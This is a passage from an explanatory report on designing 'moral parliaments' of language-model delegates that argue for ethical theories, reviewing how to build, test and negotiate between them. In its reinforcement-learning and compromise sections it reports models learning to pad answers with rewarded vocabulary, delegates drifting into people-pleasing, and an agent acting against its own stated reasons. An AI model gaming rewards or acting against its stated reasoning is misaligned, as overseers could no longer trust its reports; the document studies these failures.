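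Ouwerx and colleagues offer sample answers, written in 2023 by Anthropic's language model Claude, as targets for the generator. These answers show how easily a delegate can fail to express its theory clearly. Asked whether it is okay to lie to children about Santa Claus, the virtue ethicist replies that "honesty and wonder can coexist in childhood", which doesn't answer the question. The deontologist opposes a cap on chief executives' pay because market contracts must be upheld. A libertarian might say that, but it doesn't follow from deontology.

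The design has no part that accepts or refuses deals, although the modifier comes close when it rewrites other delegates' answers to make them acceptable under its own theory. The evaluator returns only a number, so a builder who wants people to be able to check the deliberation should make it write its reason before the score. One capable language model could play all three parts under different instructions. This would be cheaper, but a misreading of the theory would then affect all three.

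### Theories as machine-readable rules

Before language models could generate moral arguments, researchers tried to write moral theories in a form that ordinary programs could read. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (Rautenbach and Keet, 2020) does this for utilitarianism, egoism, Kantianism and Christian divine command theory, on which an act is right if God wills it. Each theory is a file in XML, a standard format for structured data. The file specifies whether acts or consequences matter, who counts morally, on whose behalf the machine is reasoning, and which principles apply.

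A principle is a short label marked as good or bad. The Kantian file has two principles, "universallyWillable" (good) and "mereMeans" (bad). The utilitarian file has five, one for each level of psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs. A user who doesn't value love can delete the principle for it.

A program can't use the labels without some way to apply them, and Rautenbach and Keet didn't build one. They worked through cases themselves to show how such a program might reason. In one, Mia, an injured alcoholic who is already very drunk, asks her care robot for another drink. Under the egoist file, the robot refuses, because the drink would harm her and she is too drunk for her request to count. Under the Kantian file, it has to serve her, because refusing would use her as a means to the robot's own goal of healing her. Many Kantians would say the opposite, that the robot would fail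 to respect Mia's capacity for rational choice by helping her drink it away, and the label "mereMeans" doesn't settle which reading is right. When two principles in a file conflict, the design reports the conflict and makes no decision.

Current language models supply the missing step by reading "mereMeans" and applying it to a case nobody planned for, although a two-line file leaves the model to fill in most of the theory. Two features of the older approach are still worth copying. A fixed set of fields makes the builder answer questions such as who counts morally, and Rautenbach and Keet don't let the theory change while the system is running.

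### A written brief

The easiest way to build a delegate is to give a general-purpose language model a written brief and tell it to argue for the theory. This takes about a page of text and no training data, and anyone can read the brief and object to it.

Even small models respond to such instructions. Xu and Sun asked three open models, with seven to nine billion parameters, to decide moral dilemmas as a Kantian or as a utilitarian. A separate model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how far it applied each theory. Asking for one theory raised that theory's score and lowered the other's, and the two changes added up to between 0.75 and 1 point. The total fell in this range whether the instruction only named the theory or also defined it, so the models had evidently already learned some version of both theories. A brief is therefore mainly useful for settling the points on which versions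 of a theory differ.

These disagreements can occur within a single text. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote a ten-article constitution for a deontological AI. Its first article says that good outcomes never justify breaking a moral constraint, while its last allows moderate deontologists to make exceptions in a catastrophe. A delegate with this constitution would have to choose between the two articles in a high-stakes case such as a deadly outbreak.

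The following brief for the outbreak case is an illustration. It borrows some themes from that constitution, and nobody has tested it.

> You represent deontology in the hospital's moral parliament. Judge options by the duties they keep or break, not by how much good they do. Patients gave the hospital their records so that it could treat them. Using the records for anything else without consent wrongs those patients, and the wrong is worse if someone can identify them. Breaking a duty is worse than failing to prevent a harm that the hospital did not cause. An emergency does not cancel a duty. If you think a catastrophe is likely, say so and ask for a human decision. For every option, name the duty at stake, then give a score from 0 to 1. Give 1 only to an option that breaks no duty. Propose new options that respect consent. Accept a compromise if it scores higher than what you expect from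 the vote, but record which duty it breaks.

Small changes to the brief could change the hospital's decision. The clause about identifying patients makes the delegate score the ward counts above the named records. Without it, the delegate might score both at 0 and have no reason to compromise. This gives the brief's writer power over the outcome, so someone else should check it. Del Pinal and colleagues checked their constitutions by removing the labels and asking two other language models to rate how well each text reflected its theory.

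A prompted delegate typically fails by reasoning well and then acting against its reasons. In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, play five moral theories, and used its judgements to train a simulated robot to fetch milk across a grid. The robot was supposed to comfort the five crying babies on the grid and avoid waking the six sleeping ones. Sometimes the model noted a sleeping baby to the right, stated that moving there went against its moral goals, and moved right anyway to get closer to the milk, even though moving up would also have brought it closer.

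Dubey and colleagues attribute the mistake to weak spatial reasoning. GPT-4o, OpenAI's best model at the time, did better with a similar prompt, and newer models should make this mistake less often. In a parliament, the mistake would be hard to spot because anyone who read only the delegate's argument would find it sound. The builder should automatically check that each delegate's scores and votes match the reasons it gave.

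The theory in the brief affects behaviour. When the prompt asked the model only to be "moral", the robot woke more sleeping babies and comforted fewer crying ones than when the prompt named a theory. But the effect isn't always what a philosopher would expect. In a driving simulation where the car could rescue trapped grandmothers, the consequentialist version tended to stay in its lane and rescued fewer of them than the other versions did.

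### Worked examples in the prompt

The builder puts a few dozen scored answers in the delegate's prompt as examples, because a brief can set a scale from 0 to 1 without making clear what a score of 0.45 means. The model then scores new answers in the same way.

Ouwerx and colleagues gave their evaluators 40 examples, each scored for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. They also looked at ETHICS, an existing collection of labelled moral examples, but its labels are only yes or no. Someone who knows the theories can produce 40 examples in a day, and revising them requires no retraining.

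The drawback is that the model also learns from the scorers' inconsistencies. In three of the 40 examples, the question is whether one may lie to prevent harm, and the answer is yes. Their deontology scores are 0, 0.2 and 0.3, and their virtue ethics scores are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6. The slight differences in the answers' wording hardly explain the gaps. In the outbreak case, the deontological delegate should accept the ward counts by a margin of only 0.05, so an error a third as large as the spread in the deontology scores would be enough to make it refuse. Two people should score the examples independently and discuss every large difference. Some examples should also come from the hospital's own work.

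### Steering a model from the inside

A builder with access to a language model's internals can try to change its moral leaning without retraining it, by steering. As the model writes, each of its layers passes a long list of numbers to the next. Steering adds a fixed list, called a vector, to those numbers to push the output in a chosen direction.

Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, let the user set a weight for utilitarianism and a weight for deontology that add up to 1. They tested the method on three older open models with six to seven billion parameters. Using 31,900 labelled examples from ETHICS, they first look for layers where the two theories rely on the same components and then diverge, and they block the branch for the unwanted theory. They then use 14,167 everyday dilemmas from Reddit to find a direction *u* for utilitarianism and a direction *d* for deontology.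 Finally, they make the smallest change to the layer's numbers *h* that satisfies

k × (d − u) · h = log(weight on deontology / weight on utilitarianism)

where *k* is a scaling constant. With equal weights, the right-hand side is 0 and the model should lean neither way. With 0.6 on utilitarianism and 0.4 on deontology, it is about −0.41, a mild push towards utilitarianism.

Yuan and colleagues report that the models' leaning followed the chosen weights on 495 further dilemmas and that the models lost little general ability. However, their main measures are whether an answer names utilitarianism or deontology, and how likely the model is to write either name next. A model could score well by changing the label and keeping the same reasoning, although they also report a human evaluation that supports the method. A 60/40 setting also produces one blended model rather than separate delegates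 that can negotiate. A parliament would need only the blocking step, which aims to produce a model that reasons from one theory.

Xu and Sun give a stronger reason for doubt. In the same three models that responded well to instructions, they built one vector for Kantian ethics and another for utilitarianism by recording how the layer's numbers changed when they asked the model for the theory instead of a neutral answer. Both vectors moved both theories' scores in the same way. At the stronger setting, between a twentieth and a third of the paired answers were word-for-word identical. Most of each vector represented a general request to apply some ethical theory, and only 5–8% of its squared length was specific to one theory. The same method did separate an optimistic tone from a pessimistic one, so the problem seems to be how much the two theories share.

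Yuan and colleagues derive their directions by contrasting the two theories, so this result doesn't refute their method. Still, Xu and Sun point out that they didn't compare their results against a competing theory's vector. Without that comparison, a builder could end up with two delegates that both represent ethics in general. For now, a written instruction is simpler and better supported.

### Supervised fine-tuning

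In supervised fine-tuning, the builder collects questions with answers that fit the theory and trains the model to give similar answers. A large model can write most of this training data. After training, the delegate doesn't need a long brief.

Del Pinal and colleagues started with Mistral 7B, a small open model, which they had trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. It answered prompts such as one asking whether morning or night is the better time to rob a convenience store. A much larger model then used a constitution to criticise each answer and rewrote it. They used four constitutions, one each for consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics and an AI that defers to humans. The training set for each constitution contained 500 rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones.

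Del Pinal and colleagues tested whether the models had learned the theories by asking them whether they would say each of 360 statements. One statement was that people have a duty to follow moral rules whatever the consequences. A model could score up to four points for agreeing more with its own theory than with the others, and up to four for agreeing with its own theory more than the other models did. The consequentialist and virtue-ethics models scored 8 out of 8, the deontological model 6 and the deferential model 4.

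Del Pinal and colleagues then replaced the varied safety examples with ones about only harassment or only illegal acts. The deontological models trained this way scored 8 and the consequentialist models 7, so examples on one narrow topic were enough to produce a much broader moral leaning. But these scores are based on ranks, so they don't measure how strong the leaning was. The virtue-ethics result is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the starting model already tended to agree with virtue ethics.

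A fine-tuned model may not act on the beliefs it states. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o into a "rational" agent and a "moral" one for strategic games. A fairly small training set changed their behaviour substantially, but both sometimes chose actions that didn't fit their stated beliefs. Agreeing that duties matter also doesn't tell a delegate how to score a specific option, such as giving ward counts 0.45. Training data for a delegate should therefore include scored options and accepted or refused compromises, which none of these datasets has. It should also come from a single constitution, since Del Pinal and colleagues warn that mixing theories could leave a model with several half-formed characters that behave unpredictably in new situations.

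### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own answers and learns to favor those that earn a higher reward. *MoralReason* comes closest to the training that Ouwerx and colleagues planned for their generator, but it uses fixed labels instead of an evaluator. To produce the labels, Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through each dilemma once for each theory, and the action it chose counted as the correct answer for that theory. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was then trained separately for each theory on 119 dilemmas where the theories disagreed.

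The model earned 3 points for choosing the labelled action, lost 1 for choosing the other, and lost 3 if its choice was unclear. It also earned 0.3 points for each word it used from a list associated with the theory, up to a maximum of 2. The paper argues that this cap stops a model from making up for the wrong choice with the right vocabulary, and the right choice always scores at least 2 points more than the wrong one. But the method compares four answers to the same dilemma. When all four choose the same action, their scores differ only by vocabulary, so the model learns to use more of the listed words.

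The results come from 50 dilemmas that the model had not trained on, with prompts that didn't mention any theory.

| Trained towards | Score before training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontology | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 |

These figures make the training look more successful than it was, because they are the best scores at any point in training, chosen using the same 50 dilemmas that measured success. The deontological model's score peaked halfway through training and then fell. A formula also rescales the scores for the three theories to add up to 1, so 0.964 doesn't mean that the model chose the utilitarian action 96% of the time. Training towards virtue ethics only lowered the score for that theory, perhaps because the model already leaned towards it.

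The labels limit what a delegate can learn. In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier can't fight now but soon will, and killing him is labeled the utilitarian choice. A rule utilitarian would probably object that everyone is safer when armies spare the wounded. A delegate trained on this label learns Claude's reading of utilitarianism, and the builder may never notice that other readings exist.

Training also bears on whether a delegate should represent a theory or follow it, which the textbook left open. The *MoralReason* models applied their theory without a prompt telling them to. If someone copied a utilitarian delegate trained this way out of the parliament and gave it tools, it might act on utilitarianism with no deontologist to stop it, the kind of danger D'Alessandro describes. A prompted delegate loses its assignment when someone removes the brief. But it may hold to its theory less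 firmly in a long negotiation, and it might drift towards virtue ethics, since the starting models in both training studies leaned that way.

The builder should start with the strongest general model available, a written brief, and a few dozen carefully scored examples, and train the delegate only if it still misapplies its theory. A builder who does train one should guard it as carefully as any other powerful system with a single moral theory built into it.

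## Checking whether a delegate understands its theory

A delegate can use all the right words and still misrepresent its theory. Language models are trained on a great deal of moral philosophy, so they can write about duty or overall wellbeing even if they can't work out what either requires in a new case. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, call this the facsimile problem: a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Whether or not a machine can ever truly understand anything, a delegate that only imitates its theory may go wrong in cases nobody has tested.

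In the outbreak case, the deontological delegate could fail in four ways:

- It reaches the wrong verdict. It gives the named records a high score because saving lives is a duty, and ignores the duty to the patients.
- It reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason. It votes to withhold the records because a leak could lead to lawsuits, so it would change its vote if the hospital had good insurance.
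- It misses a fact that matters. Forty pages into the attached files, a form shows that a third of the patients agreed to let researchers use their records, and the delegate never mentions it.
- It drifts towards the base model's own moral outlook. It starts by defending consent and ends up recommending whatever the model would have told any user who asked.

Comparing a delegate's verdicts with an answer key catches only wrong verdicts, so a delegate can pass without understanding its theory if the base model would give the same verdicts on those cases anyway.

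### What researchers have tested so far

Snoswell and colleagues reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. The table shows how many of the papers did each thing.

| What the paper did | Papers (out of 69) |
|---|---|
| Asked for a verdict on a case | 68 |
| Used a fixed set of cases | 66 |
| Compared verdicts with a reference answer | 52 |
| Asked the model to justify its verdict | 33 |
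| Tested whether the model weighs the relevant facts | 23 |
| Tested whether a prompt can change the model's moral outlook | 13 |
| Tested whether the model knows when it needs more information | 3 |
| Tested whether the justification was the real basis for the verdict | 0 |

A prompted delegate relies on its brief to change the model's outlook, but only 13 of these papers tested whether this works. Only one gave models raw information and left them to find what mattered. In the others, researchers had already picked out the important facts, which Snoswell and colleagues compare to doing 99% of the work for the model. Their literature searches ended in July 2025, and several newer studies have started to fill these gaps.

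### Noticing the facts that matter

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, ran two experiments on whether models can find the relevant facts for themselves. In the first, six models and some members of the public answered questions about 12 published dilemmas. The questions covered which features of each case mattered, how much and why, what to conclude, and what further information would help. Then 590 people compared the answers in pairs. No model did worse than the public on any question, and four did better at identifying the features that mattered.

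For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new cases from unpublished stories, removed morally loaded language, and left the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. Three of the six models now did worse than the public at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's performance dropped the most. The published estimates imply a judge would prefer its answer to the public's about 53% of the time in the first experiment and 41% in the second.

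The clutter may not explain the whole drop. The models could have seen the published dilemmas in training, which would have inflated their first results. In both experiments, the researchers chose the best of several human answers to each case but used each model's first answer. The models were from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3.

A team with some of the same members got better results with models from early 2026. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases. The models saw a clean version of each case and versions with clutter, such as an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details or an old chat history. A separate program then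 scored how similar the lists were in meaning, up to a maximum of 1. Lists for clean and cluttered versions of the same case averaged 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. A very small, older model scored close to the unrelated level under several kinds of clutter, so the measure can detect failure.

This is encouraging, but a model whose list omits the consent form in both versions of the case still gets full marks for stability. A stable list also doesn't guarantee a stable verdict. Zhu and Lazar report in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) that an earlier study, *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), found that irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Their own study used the same emotional stories and found that the lists hardly changed in meaning.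 Perhaps newer models are harder to distract, or a distraction can change what a model concludes without changing what it lists. A builder should test both the lists and the verdicts.

What counts as relevant for a delegate also depends on its theory. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested 22 models and found that nearly all of them changed their judgements depending on how the case presented consequences, how emotionally vivid it was, and how close the people in it were to each other. That may be sensible in a general adviser, but a delegate has to override this tendency in the underlying model when it conflicts with the delegate's theory. A utilitarian delegate should count a stranger's welfare as much as a sister's, and a strict Kantian delegate shouldn't approve of a lie because it does more good.

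### Reasoning within a named theory

The closest existing test of a delegate's main job is a set of 150 cases in *MoReBench* (2025) that check whether a model can reason within a particular moral theory. There are 30 cases each for Kantian deontology, Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, Aristotle's virtue ethics, and two theories on which morality rests on agreement between people. *MoReBench* also has 1,000 other moral dilemmas. For each of these, one of 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria that good reasoning should meet or avoid, and a second expert reviewed them.

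The models, which included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, favored Bentham's and Kant's theories. The paper suggests that common training methods may be the cause. If so, the other theories could get weaker advocates in a parliament even when every delegate has an equally careful brief.

The paper's overall assessment of the models' moral reasoning was pessimistic, and Zhu and Lazar dispute it. They asked models to write the criteria, as the philosophers had. On 100 cases, the lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' criteria, while the same models' ordinary answers scored 68 to 72. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting them raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

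They conclude that models can identify more moral considerations than they include in their answers. This seems right, although the listing task may be too easy. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81.2% of the philosophers' points, almost as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a long list of general points may be enough to score well. Still, the gap between lists and answers suggests that a simple improvement would be to have each delegate list the considerations that matter to its theory before it argues.

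### How easily a theory becomes a caricature

The sample answers that Claude wrote for Ouwerx and colleagues show how a model can misunderstand a moral theory. The appendix to their paper lists 23 moral questions, each with one-line answers for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics.

The utilitarian answers rarely commit to anything. Nineteen of the 23 contain the word "if", and the other four contain "could" or "might". Asked whether to stop a bully, the utilitarian says "only if it improves overall wellbeing", which restates the theory without applying it. A real utilitarian would estimate the effects and usually conclude that someone should stop the bully. A delegate that said to release the patients' names "if it reduces suffering" would not help the hospital decide.

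Other utilitarian answers replace everyone's welfare with one narrow measure. In one, whether to report a cheating colleague depends on the company's culture, which leaves out the welfare of the company's customers. In another, whether former prisoners should vote depends on reoffending rates, which leaves out the welfare of the former prisoners themselves.

The deontological answers are firmer, but their reasons often come from outside deontology. One answer is that animals have rights "due to their capacity to suffer", which is the classic utilitarian reason for caring about animals. Kant thought we have no direct duties to them. Another is that capital punishment is wrong because killing is wrong in all circumstances, yet Kant thought justice required the execution of murderers. The answer to someone asking whether to take out a payday loan is that "usury takes advantage", which is a complaint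 about the lender. Some deontologists would defend one or another of these answers, but it is hard to find a single version of deontology that supports them all.

People, not Claude, chose the scores in the 40 examples for the delegates' evaluators, and several of these are just as odd.

| Answer | Deontology | Utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| We must help a stranger even at great personal sacrifice | 0.8 | 0.6 |
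| Humans may eat meat, despite the suffering of animals | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Patients may refuse life-saving treatment for religious reasons, because their autonomy comes first | 0.6 | 0 |
| The state should not execute anyone, even for terrible crimes | 1 | 0.1 |

The scores for self-sacrifice look reversed. Critics often complain that utilitarianism demands too much sacrifice, while many deontologists consider great sacrifices admirable but optional. To defend the 0.7 for eating meat, a utilitarian would have to argue that people's enjoyment outweighs the animals' suffering. The 0.1 for abolishing the death penalty conflicts with the position of Bentham, who campaigned for abolition.

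The scores for refusing treatment would do the most damage in a hospital. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, wrote one of the best-known defences of letting adults run their own lives, so utilitarianism's score of 0 is hard to justify. An evaluator that learned from this example might treat a patient's consent as having no value to utilitarians and only moderate value to deontologists. Virtue ethics gets 0.8 for sacrificing one life to save many and 0.6 for refusing to sacrifice one to save five, so its delegate could approve of either.

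Current models would write better one-line answers than Claude did in 2023, but they would learn the same caricatures from the scores, which came from people.

### Why agreement between delegates is weak evidence

If a utilitarian, a Kantian and a virtue ethicist independently reach the same conclusion, it probably doesn't depend on any one theory. Three delegates that share a base model aren't independent in this way, because they have the same factual knowledge and blind spots even though their briefs differ.

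Suppose each of three delegates misses an important fact in 10% of cases. If they miss facts independently, all three miss the same one in only 0.1% of cases. If half of each delegate's misses come from a blind spot in the shared model, all three miss it in about 5% of cases, or fifty times as often. In the outbreak case, an impostor might send the request from an address outside the health authority. If no delegate noticed, all three would agree to send the ward counts, and the log would show no disagreement.

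Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (Shi and Scherrer, 2024) describes a May 2023 survey that put about 1,400 dilemmas to 28 models. In the ambiguous dilemmas, most models had no clear preference, but four large commercial models from different developers did, and they tended to prefer the same actions. Shi and Scherrer suspect that training on human preferences was responsible.

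The results of Ouwerx and colleagues support the same conclusion. They gave their 40 scored examples to Claude, ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and then had each one score 20 new answers that people had also scored. On utilitarianism, all three models differed from the people in the same direction on 12 of the 20 answers. If a coin toss had decided the direction of each difference, we'd expect about five. For example, the people gave the answer that it is wrong to make money by exploiting people's weaknesses a score of 0.8 for utilitarianism, while the models gave it 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. The people seem to be right, because exploitation usually does more harm than good.

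The three models learned from the same examples, which may explain some of the overlap, and some of the scores people gave are doubtful. Even so, three models agreeing about utilitarianism shouldn't count as three independent confirmations.

Giving each theory a different base model could also let the delegate with the best model win arguments it should lose. It is probably better to give every delegate the same strong model and have a model from another developer list the important facts before the debate begins. Builders should also record how often delegates fail on the same test case. If two delegates each fail on 10 of 100 cases, we would expect them to fail together on about one by chance. If they fail together on six, their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

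### A test for accepting or rejecting a delegate

The following test is a proposal. Most of its parts come from the studies above, and nobody has run it as a whole.

The builder starts with new, unpublished cases on which the theories disagree. The unmodified base model answers them first, with no brief. Suppose it gives the utilitarian answer to 70 of 100 cases. A utilitarian delegate that ignored its brief would also get 70 right, which looks like a decent score. Only the other 30 cases can show whether the delegate follows its theory or the base model, so the builder should write more cases like those. The builder should also retest the delegate on some of them after a long negotiation to check for drift.

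Each case then needs variants in which one thing changes. In the outbreak case, the scores for releasing named records should respond as follows.

| Change | Utilitarian delegate | Deontological delegate |
|---|---|---|
| The names would prevent 200 infections, not 5 | Rises sharply | Hardly moves |
| Every patient has signed a consent form for this use | Rises slightly, because patients will keep trusting the hospital | Rises sharply |
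| The person asking is a famous professor | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| The options appear in a different order | Stays the same | Stays the same |

Rewording a case can change a model's answer even when it wouldn't change a person's. The survey that Shi and Scherrer describe asked each question in six versions, using three wordings with the two options in both orders. It separately measured how consistently a model answered when the same version was repeated and how consistently it answered across versions. If a delegate always repeats its answer to one version but changes it when the options are swapped, it may be picking whichever option comes first.

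The variants also help to test whether a delegate's verdicts depend on its stated reasons. None of the 69 papers in the review by Snoswell and colleagues tested this. If the deontological delegate says that it withheld the names because the patients hadn't consented, the builder adds the consent forms and runs the case again. If the verdict stays the same, that suggests consent wasn't the real reason, unless the delegate can point to another duty that still applies. The builder should also change facts that the delegate never mentioned, such as the hospital's insurance. If the verdict changes, the delegate was relying on something it didn't disclose. These checks show whether people can use the delegate's reasons to predict what it will do next, though they can't reveal everything that happens inside the model.

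Philosophers who hold the theory should then grade the reasoning, because someone who rejects utilitarianism, for example, may accept a caricature of it as accurate. Members of the public may not be good judges either. In the second experiment by Kilov and colleagues, public raters scored professional philosophers' answers no higher than those of ordinary people. The philosophers' answers may have been no better, or the raters may have missed the difference.

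The grading should be blind. For each case, the philosophers would see four unlabelled answers: one from the delegate, one from a rival theory's delegate, one from the base model without a brief, and one from a philosopher who holds the theory. They can use the three criteria that Xu and Sun gave their AI graders: whether the answer uses the theory's standard, whether it applies that standard to the facts of the case, and whether this supports the conclusion. An answer gets 0, 1 or 2 points on each criterion, and no points for using the theory's name or reaching the expected verdict.

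Scoring the rival's answer too lets evaluators separate understanding of one theory from general moral fluency. Suppose the deontological delegate's answer gets 5 out of 6 for deontology, and the utilitarian delegate's answer to the same case gets 4 on the same scale. Then most of the deontological delegate's 5 points came from qualities that any thoughtful moral answer would have.

With 60 cases, four answers to each and three graders, the philosophers would make 720 judgements per theory. At five minutes each, these would take 60 hours. A hospital system could pay for that, but not every time someone edits the brief.

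AI graders could do the repeat tests, but only after the builder has compared their grades with the philosophers'. Xu and Sun's two AI graders agreed only weakly on how Kantian an answer was. In *MoReBench*, the best AI grader scored about 77 out of 100 on a measure of how well its decisions matched an expert's. Using AI graders is also circular, which Kilov and colleagues compare to "having the students mark each other's homework". To trust an AI grader's view of what matters morally, the builder must already know that the grader has the ability the test is supposed to measure.

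A perfect score on 60 cases is also good evidence only that a delegate's failure rate is below 5%, because a delegate that fails 5% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing them all. Equally good evidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 cases without a failure. Both figures hold only if the test cases resemble the ones the delegate will face in use.

If a delegate fails and a better brief doesn't help, the builder shouldn't give its seats to the other theories, because a model's poor grasp of a theory isn't evidence that the theory is false. A person who knows the theory could vote in the delegate's place, or the system could refer cases to people when that theory's votes might decide the outcome.

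### When philosophers disagree about the theory

Philosophers disagree about what their own theories imply, which can make it hard to tell whether a delegate has got its theory right. Kantians, for example, have argued for more than two centuries about whether one may lie to a murderer at the door. Kant said one may not, so a grader who thinks his theory permits the lie would fail a delegate for giving Kant's own answer.

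Testing the delegate against the version of the theory in its brief partly solves this problem. If the brief says that no emergency cancels a duty, graders can check whether the delegate follows that rule even if they disagree about whether it is the best reading of Kant. Graders can also, to some extent, judge reasoning separately from conclusions. For 30 of the *MoReBench* dilemmas, experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions, and the two sets received almost the same average scores, 0.53 and 0.55.

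The builder can also measure how much the theory's supporters disagree. Five philosophers who hold the theory answer each case separately, before they see any delegate's answer. If at least four agree, theirs is the expected verdict. Otherwise, any verdict that one of them can defend is acceptable, but the delegate has to recognise that the theory's supporters disagree. This follows the standard that Snoswell and colleagues propose for moral competence in general. They would check that verdicts fall within a reasonable range and are consistent across similar cases, that the reasons are adequate, and that any mistakes are ones a reasonable person might make.

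A delegate can still get its theory wrong, even though philosophers disagree about some cases. No school of utilitarians thinks that a company's culture is all that matters when a colleague cheats, and no deontologist should tell a borrower not to take a loan because the lender is behaving badly. A test can catch mistakes like these even if its graders disagree about whether to lie to the murderer at the door.

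The objection is strongest for the hardest cases, where a parliament would also be most useful. If the philosophers split three to two on whether deontology allows the hospital to release ward counts, no test can show that the delegate's score of 0.45 is correct. The builder can record the range of scores the philosophers would accept, say 0.3 to 0.6, and rerun the vote at both ends. At 0.3, the delegate prefers a lottery it has a 40% chance of winning over releasing the ward counts, and at 0.6 it accepts the release. The hospital's decision would then depend on a dispute among deontologists, so a person should make that decision.

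## Running the negotiation between delegates

Delegates that understand their theories still need rules for dealing with one another. The designer has to decide whether they debate, edit each other's proposals or submit arguments to a program, and when the discussion ends. These choices can change the outcome even if the theories, seats and facts stay the same.

### Passing drafts around a circle

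Simultaneous Modification, the procedure of Ouwerx and colleagues, replaces debate with editing. The delegates form a circle, and the procedure runs as follows:

1. Every delegate drafts an answer to the question.
2. Each draft moves to the next delegate in the circle, which edits it.
3. The drafts keep moving until each has passed through every delegate except its author.
4. Every delegate's evaluator scores every finished draft from 0 to 1.
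5. The system multiplies each score by the credence in that delegate's theory, adds up the results for each draft, and picks the draft with the highest total.

The last step is MEC applied to the finished drafts, so the editing affects the decision only by changing which answers are available.

Ouwerx and colleagues illustrate this with twenty people stranded on a desert island with little food. The deontologist's draft gives everyone an equal share, because everyone has an equal right to food. The utilitarian edits it first, making each share proportional to the calories that person says they need. The virtue ethicist keeps this and adds that survivors mustn't lie about how much they need.

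The finished answer improves on the draft in some ways. It accounts for people needing different amounts of food, and its rule against lying closes a loophole that the utilitarian's edit had opened. But the first edit removed the equal share, which was the deontologist's main point, and the deontologist never gets the draft back and can only give the result a low score. A builder could add a final pass in which authors see their edited drafts and may restore one thing.

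The order in which the delegates sit around the circle may also matter. If the virtue ethicist had edited the deontologist's draft first, the equal share might have lasted longer. Three delegates can sit in only two orders, so a builder could run both and check whether the same answer wins.

The example has no scores and no winner. Ouwerx and colleagues proposed these editing rounds but didn't test them, so there is no evidence yet that trained delegates would edit this sensibly.

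### Rewarding compromise without rewarding surrender

In training, the reward for a delegate's modifier, the part that edits other delegates' drafts, has three terms:

- how well the edited answer fits its own theory, according to its own evaluator
- the credence-weighted total of all the evaluators' scores
- a bonus if the edited answer has the highest total of all the drafts at that stage.

A modifier that optimised only the first term would rewrite every draft into the answer its own evaluator scores highest, while one that optimised only the other two would become what Ouwerx and colleagues call a "people pleaser". They therefore make the bonus negligible for answers that the modifier's own evaluator scores below a threshold, and increase it above that threshold.

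A simplified version of the outbreak case shows how the terms interact. Suppose the deontological delegate is editing the utilitarian's draft and can turn it into any of the three options. Its reward is the plain sum of the three terms.

| The edited draft recommends | Own score | Weighted total | Reward before any bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: named records | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B: nothing without consent | 1 | 0.40 | 1.40 |
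| C: counts by ward | 0.45 | 0.57 | 1.02 |

Without a bonus, the delegate does best by writing in option B. If the ward counts would win, a bonus of more than 0.38 makes them the better choice. But if another draft already has a total of 0.58, only the named records can win, and a bonus of more than 0.80 would lead the deontologist to recommend releasing them.

The threshold prevents this, because the deontologist's own evaluator scores the named records at 0. But a threshold of 0.5 would be too high, because the ward counts would earn no bonus either and the delegate would go back to insisting on option B. The builder needs a threshold well below 0.45 in this case, and a different case might need a different one.

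A delegate that works from a written brief doesn't need this training, because its brief can include a similar rule, such as never returning an edit that it would score below 0.3. A written rule would be easier to test and change.

### A panel that debates and then votes

*Simulating Ethics* (2025) and the Uehiro Oxford Institute's blog post *Press Replay on Ethics* describe ADEPT, a system that is closer to a human committee. Six language-model personas make opening statements, rebut one another, and vote by secret ballot. The system logs every line. Plain text files set out each persona's moral commitments, preferred questions and reading list.

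The test case was a pandemic in which a hospital had too few ventilators. The panel chose between four policies:

- Reassess: give ventilators to the patients most likely to survive, check every 48 hours, and move a ventilator if its patient's outlook collapses.
- Lottery: rank patients by their chances, and break ties with a lottery that slightly favours people from deprived areas and health service staff.
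- Keep: allocate each ventilator once and withdraw it only if treatment becomes futile.
- Key workers: reassess as in the first policy, but give essential workers extra points.

Four personas sat on both of two panels, and the other two seats changed.

| Persona | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | Reassess | Lottery |
| Intensive care nurse | Reassess | Lottery |
| Disability-rights advocate | Lottery | Lottery |
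| Virtue ethicist | Lottery | Keep |
| Catholic bioethicist | Lottery | not present |
| Care ethicist | Lottery | not present |
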